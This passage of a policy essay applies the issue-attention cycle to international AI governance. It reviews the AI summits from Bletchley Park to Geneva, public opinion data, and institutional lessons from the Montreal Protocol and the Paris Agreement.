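Downs relied on his own impressions rather than data. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by counting every time the US federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations. They found 2,071 such changes between March 1933 and July 1982 and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. The environment had the sharpest peak, with two-thirds of its changes in the 1970s, while natural resources had one peak in the 1930s and another in the 1970s.

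Downs had also claimed that a problem gets more attention after the cycle than before it. Peters and Hogwood agreed, reporting that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade. That figure needs care, because their "1930s" lasted less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve. Dividing their counts by the actual number of years gives a more mixed result for the five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s:

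| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and cities | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. The data therefore support the weaker claim that governments stay involved in a problem after the peak, though not always more than before.

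Much of the later activity went into replacing existing organisations. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of changes in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. One reason, according to Peters and Hogwood, is that governments make mistakes when they do a lot quickly, and then have to correct them. Something similar has happened to the AI testing bodies that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the bodies' names and changed their priorities, but the bodies still test models.

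*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) gives a more hopeful account of short bursts of attention. Presidents and legislatures can handle only a few major issues at a time, while communities of specialists handle thousands at once, mostly making small adjustments. Occasionally an issue reaches presidents or legislatures, newcomers get involved, and policy changes a great deal. The institutions created at these times usually stay in place after the leaders have moved on.

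Baumgartner and colleagues use American crime policy as their example. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of people who called it the country's most important problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After that, the three measures of attention no longer moved together. Baumgartner and colleagues can't say which of the three started the process, and the case doesn't show that the money reduced crime.

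Downs also expected new institutions to outlast the public's interest, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. If they are right, the alarm of September 2026 will matter mostly through any permanent bodies and duties it leads governments to create.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The AI summits allow a rough test of these ideas, because governments have held four in less than three years and plan a fifth.

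| Summit | Stated subject | Who endorsed the main texts | What they promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To identify shared risks and build policies around them | The *International AI Safety Report* |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | Work on shared risk thresholds; safety frameworks from 16 companies | A network of testing institutes; no shared thresholds; most companies fell short, by one group's count |
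| Paris, February 2025 | "Action": open, inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 signatories, including China; not the US or Britain | Wider access and more sustainable AI | A public-interest foundation, launched with $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact": development and access | 91 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation; from companies, data on AI use and tests in more languages | Too early to judge |
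| Geneva, June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | | | |

The summits grew as their subject widened. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports that about 150 people attended the first summit, while New Delhi attracted hundreds of thousands. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories in Paris. India announced 88 for its own declaration, and the total reached 91 within days when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

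The clearest failure to follow up came between the Seoul and Paris summits. In Seoul, ministers said they would work on common thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, and companies promised to have safety frameworks by then. France hosted that next summit and gave most of it to other subjects. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and governments did not formally review the companies' promises. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the text didn't deal adequately with national security. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

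Leicht blames this on Britain's loss of control. Once other governments began to care about AI for their own reasons, they stopped going along with Britain's focus on safety. The change of government in Washington three weeks before the Paris summit probably also mattered. Neither explanation depends on boredom, one of the causes of decline in Downs's theory.

In New Delhi, companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in the country over two years. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include these risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned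 about AI, was more positive and hoped the promises would lead to binding agreements.

The summits pass from host to host, which makes continuity difficult. A government volunteers, funds the summit and chooses its theme, and no permanent staff remind it what previous hosts promised. Hosts also have their own interests. The Swiss Federal Council said in 2025 that a summit would reinforce Switzerland's position as a research and innovation hub. A host with that aim has more reason to announce new initiatives than to use the summit to check old ones.

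The 2027 AI summit in Geneva may give safety more attention. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". It also calls for partnerships and initiatives that last beyond the summit, and announces that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. Participants in a Zurich discussion also wanted tools that would remain useful after the summit, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026). But the main event has a budget of only about 6 million Swiss francs, and the United Arab Emirates will take over from Switzerland in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026), so any work that starts in Geneva will have to continue elsewhere.

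### Public concern and government priority

The summits suggest that governments' attention moved from safety to investment and access. They provide little evidence about public concern, which can stay high while governments focus on other issues.

In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was still 50% in 2025, so public concern hardly changed during the two years in which the summits turned away from safety.

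Public concern puts little pressure on a government if people rarely think about the subject. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In 2025, technology of any kind rarely drew more than about 1% of the answers. A politician could reasonably conclude that voters were worried about AI but would vote on other issues.

Environmental polls show that this kind of concern can last. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of surveys and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution among the biggest problems but still supported environmental protection. *Public opinion on the environment*, also from Resources for the Future, adds that when people agree on a goal, they tend to leave the means to their representatives. That gives specialists room to work, but also makes it easier for a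 government to do less than voters want.

Legislators talked about AI more after the Bletchley Park summit. Stanford's AI Index counted mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries and found that they rose 21% in 2024, to about nine times the 2016 level. These counts don't separate a speech about loss of control from one about subsidies for data centres. Studies of news coverage have done more to separate subjects. Fast and Horvitz's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) examined 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found that coverage of AI had increased sharply since 2009. Worries about losing control had also grown, although the articles remained more optimistic than pessimistic. The data end in 2016, so they can't be used to measure the summits' effect.

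These sources suggest that governments shifted their attention to other AI issues rather than losing interest in AI. *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, 2006) argues that serious policy change becomes more likely when a government pays more attention to an issue. That may also be true of AI, but the change need not concern safety. Governments that gave AI more time in 2025 mostly used it to attract data centres and support their own developers. Safety became a top concern again in September 2026, when the alarm brought it before Trump, Xi and the UN Security Council, outside the summit series that had originally focused on it.

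### Devices that keep work going

Any promise that needs a new decision from busy leaders is at risk. Suppose ministers have a 70% chance each year of caring enough about AI to renew an international body's mandate, independent of other years. A body that needs renewal every year has only a 17% chance of surviving five renewals, while one that needs a single renewal after five years has a 70% chance. A body that continues until governments vote to abolish it doesn't need their attention to survive.

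The UN's scientific panel has a three-year remit, and its Global Dialogue has no authorised session after May 2027, so both will soon need such decisions. Several devices can reduce this dependence:

| Device | How it helps | Example in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretariat | Staff keep records, prepare meetings and chase late promises | None for the summits | It can do little without a mandate |
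| Fixed review dates | Governments must return to the subject even in quiet years | Company frameworks due by the Paris summit | A date achieves nothing if nobody has to do the review |
| Reporting duties | Officials have regular work, and outsiders can compare results | Company reports under the Hiroshima process | Nobody may read or check the reports |
| Assured funding | Experts can plan beyond the next budget | Very little at international level | Members may refuse to pay |
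| Expert panels | New evidence reaches governments on a schedule | *International AI Safety Report* | AI may change faster than the panel can report |
| Automatic triggers | Duties begin without a new political decision | The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The measure can go out of date |

These devices work best together. The companies that made commitments in Seoul had a deadline, but no secretariat collected their frameworks and no panel was assigned to judge them. The Midas Project was left to count the frameworks, and the companies could ignore its results.

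Funding is probably the hardest commitment to secure from governments. Even compulsory membership fees work only if governments are willing to pay them. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026 still owing fees. A fund that collects several years of contributions in advance would give an AI body time to adjust if a large member left.

The EU's AI Act presumes that any model above its threshold poses systemic risk, so the developer takes on extra duties without a new vote. The European Commission can update the threshold without a new law, which helps the trigger stay useful. An international agreement would need a similar way to revise its technical parts, and the Montreal Protocol has a well-tested one.

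### How governments tightened the Montreal Protocol

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required no cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals, but the delegates asked the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol and aimed to adopt it in 1987. Governments therefore had a target date and an organiser before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole that May.

The protocol they adopted in September 1987 was also modest compared with what came later. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. They then returned to it repeatedly:

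| Year and place | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Industrial countries to cut the main CFCs by 50% by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990, London | Industrial countries to end CFC use by 2000; a fund for developing countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | The CFC deadline moved forward to 1996; controls on more chemicals |
| 2007, Montreal | The end of HCFCs, a common replacement for CFCs, brought forward by ten years |
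| 2016, Kigali | Gradual cuts in HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

The Montreal Protocol required governments to assess its controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. There are now three panels, one on the state of the ozone layer, one on the effects of ozone loss, and one on technology and costs. The third includes many engineers from industry, who can tell negotiators whether a replacement chemical works in practice.

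Governments can also tighten the limits on a listed chemical without a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided that majorities of both industrial and developing countries agree. The new limit normally takes effect about six months after members receive formal notice, and it binds those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country ratifies. Specialists and diplomats can therefore adjust limits fairly quickly, while parliaments decide on larger changes.

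The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund made it possible for poorer countries to meet the protocol's requirements. Industrial countries pay into it, usually for three years at a time, and a committee with equal numbers of industrial and developing countries decides how to spend the money. It covers the extra cost of changing factories and equipment, and helps pay for small national ozone offices. As a result, well over 100 developing countries have had officials whose job is to work on ozone, even when their ministers are focused on other issues. China and India joined the protocol only after governments had agreed on the fund.

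Factors other than the treaty's design also helped. Public concern about the environment was high when governments tightened the rules in 1990 and 1992, and scientific evidence had become much stronger. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell replacements. The changes of 2007 and 2016 are better tests of the design because ozone had largely dropped out of the news by then, but both changes also helped to slow climate change, which was still in the news. Downs had noted that parts of an old problem can become attached to a new one, and the protocol's regular meetings gave governments a place to act on such a link.

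AI differs in ways that make the same success less likely:

- Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals and still sell refrigerators. A frontier developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.
- Scientists can measure CFCs in the air without permission from the country that released them. No comparable measurement reveals what a data centre is training.
- A CFC molecule does the same damage whoever makes it. The danger from a given amount of computing changes as algorithms improve.
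- The United States helped lead the ozone talks, but it rejects global governance of AI.

The timetable would also have to change. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in the four years between ozone assessments. An AI panel would need to report at least once a year and have the power to call an earlier meeting. Governments could still copy the split between adjustments and amendments, for example by letting members update test methods by vote but requiring ratification for any new limit on development.

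### The Paris Agreement's cycle of pledges

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change also sets a regular schedule, but it lets each country choose its own target. Every five years, governments must submit a new pledge that goes further than their last one. They also report on their progress every two years and review how far their combined efforts fall short every five years. Countries are legally required to submit a pledge and pursue measures to meet it, but not to succeed. The compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

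The Paris Agreement's five-year cycle of pledges has kept climate change on governments' agendas, but only 13 of the 195 members submitted their new pledges by the February 2025 deadline. Well over 100 had done so by the end of the year. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement. Cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries explain some of that improvement, so it is hard to say how much the pledges contributed.

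The looser design can continue after a major country leaves, which is a clear advantage. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026, and the cycle has continued without it. A treaty whose common limits depended on American participation might not have survived. An AI version could begin with governments willing to publish their plans for testing models and responding to incidents, even if the United States stayed outside.

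A system of pledges and reviews, like the one used for climate, would work less well for limits on frontier AI development. Climate officials can add up pledges because most countries count emissions in tonnes, while each AI company defines dangerous capability in its own way. Reviewers could tell that a company's policy was stricter than last year's, but not how much safer all the policies made the world. A country can also miss a climate target by a few per cent and still do most of the good it promised. Pledges therefore suit work that is useful in any amount, such as testing and training staff, better than limits that fail if one leading developer breaks them.

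### When more attention does harm

Publicity can hurt an agreement's chances, so some of its supporters should not want more of it. Leicht's warning about the EU's AI Act, which nearly failed once national leaders took an interest in it, also applies to the summits. A small group of governments could concentrate on safety while few others cared about AI, but not after presidents saw a chance to attract investment.

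*Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes a related effect in domestic politics, where the amount of coverage an issue gets and how journalists frame it help determine who decides it and where. If newspapers treat model testing as a technical problem, officials from testing institutes may settle it, but if they treat it as part of a contest with China, it goes to national security advisers, who have good reasons to share less. If Hayes is right that journalists struggle to write about consensus, disagreements will often hold attention longest.

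But obscurity also has drawbacks. In Baumgartner and colleagues' account, a small community of specialists can protect a policy from outsiders for years. American nuclear power developed this way while people associated it with progress and expertise, and the arrangement began to collapse only when opponents drew attention to the dangers of nuclear power. AI companies employ many of the leading experts and would have a strong influence on any discussion that nobody else followed. Specialists also lack the authority to impose large costs, so leaving AI to them would probably produce better test methods but no limit on development.

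The kind of attention therefore matters as well as the amount. Leaders have to be involved when governments create a duty or make it much stricter. Between those decisions, technical staff can do more if ministers don't intervene, as long as the staff publish enough for outsiders to notice when something goes wrong.

Under the ozone treaty, for example, routine monitoring found a violation when hardly anyone was thinking about ozone, and brief publicity helped to end it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended by 2010, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Journalists and a campaign group then found Chinese foam manufacturers still using it, and later measurements traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about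 their earlier level.
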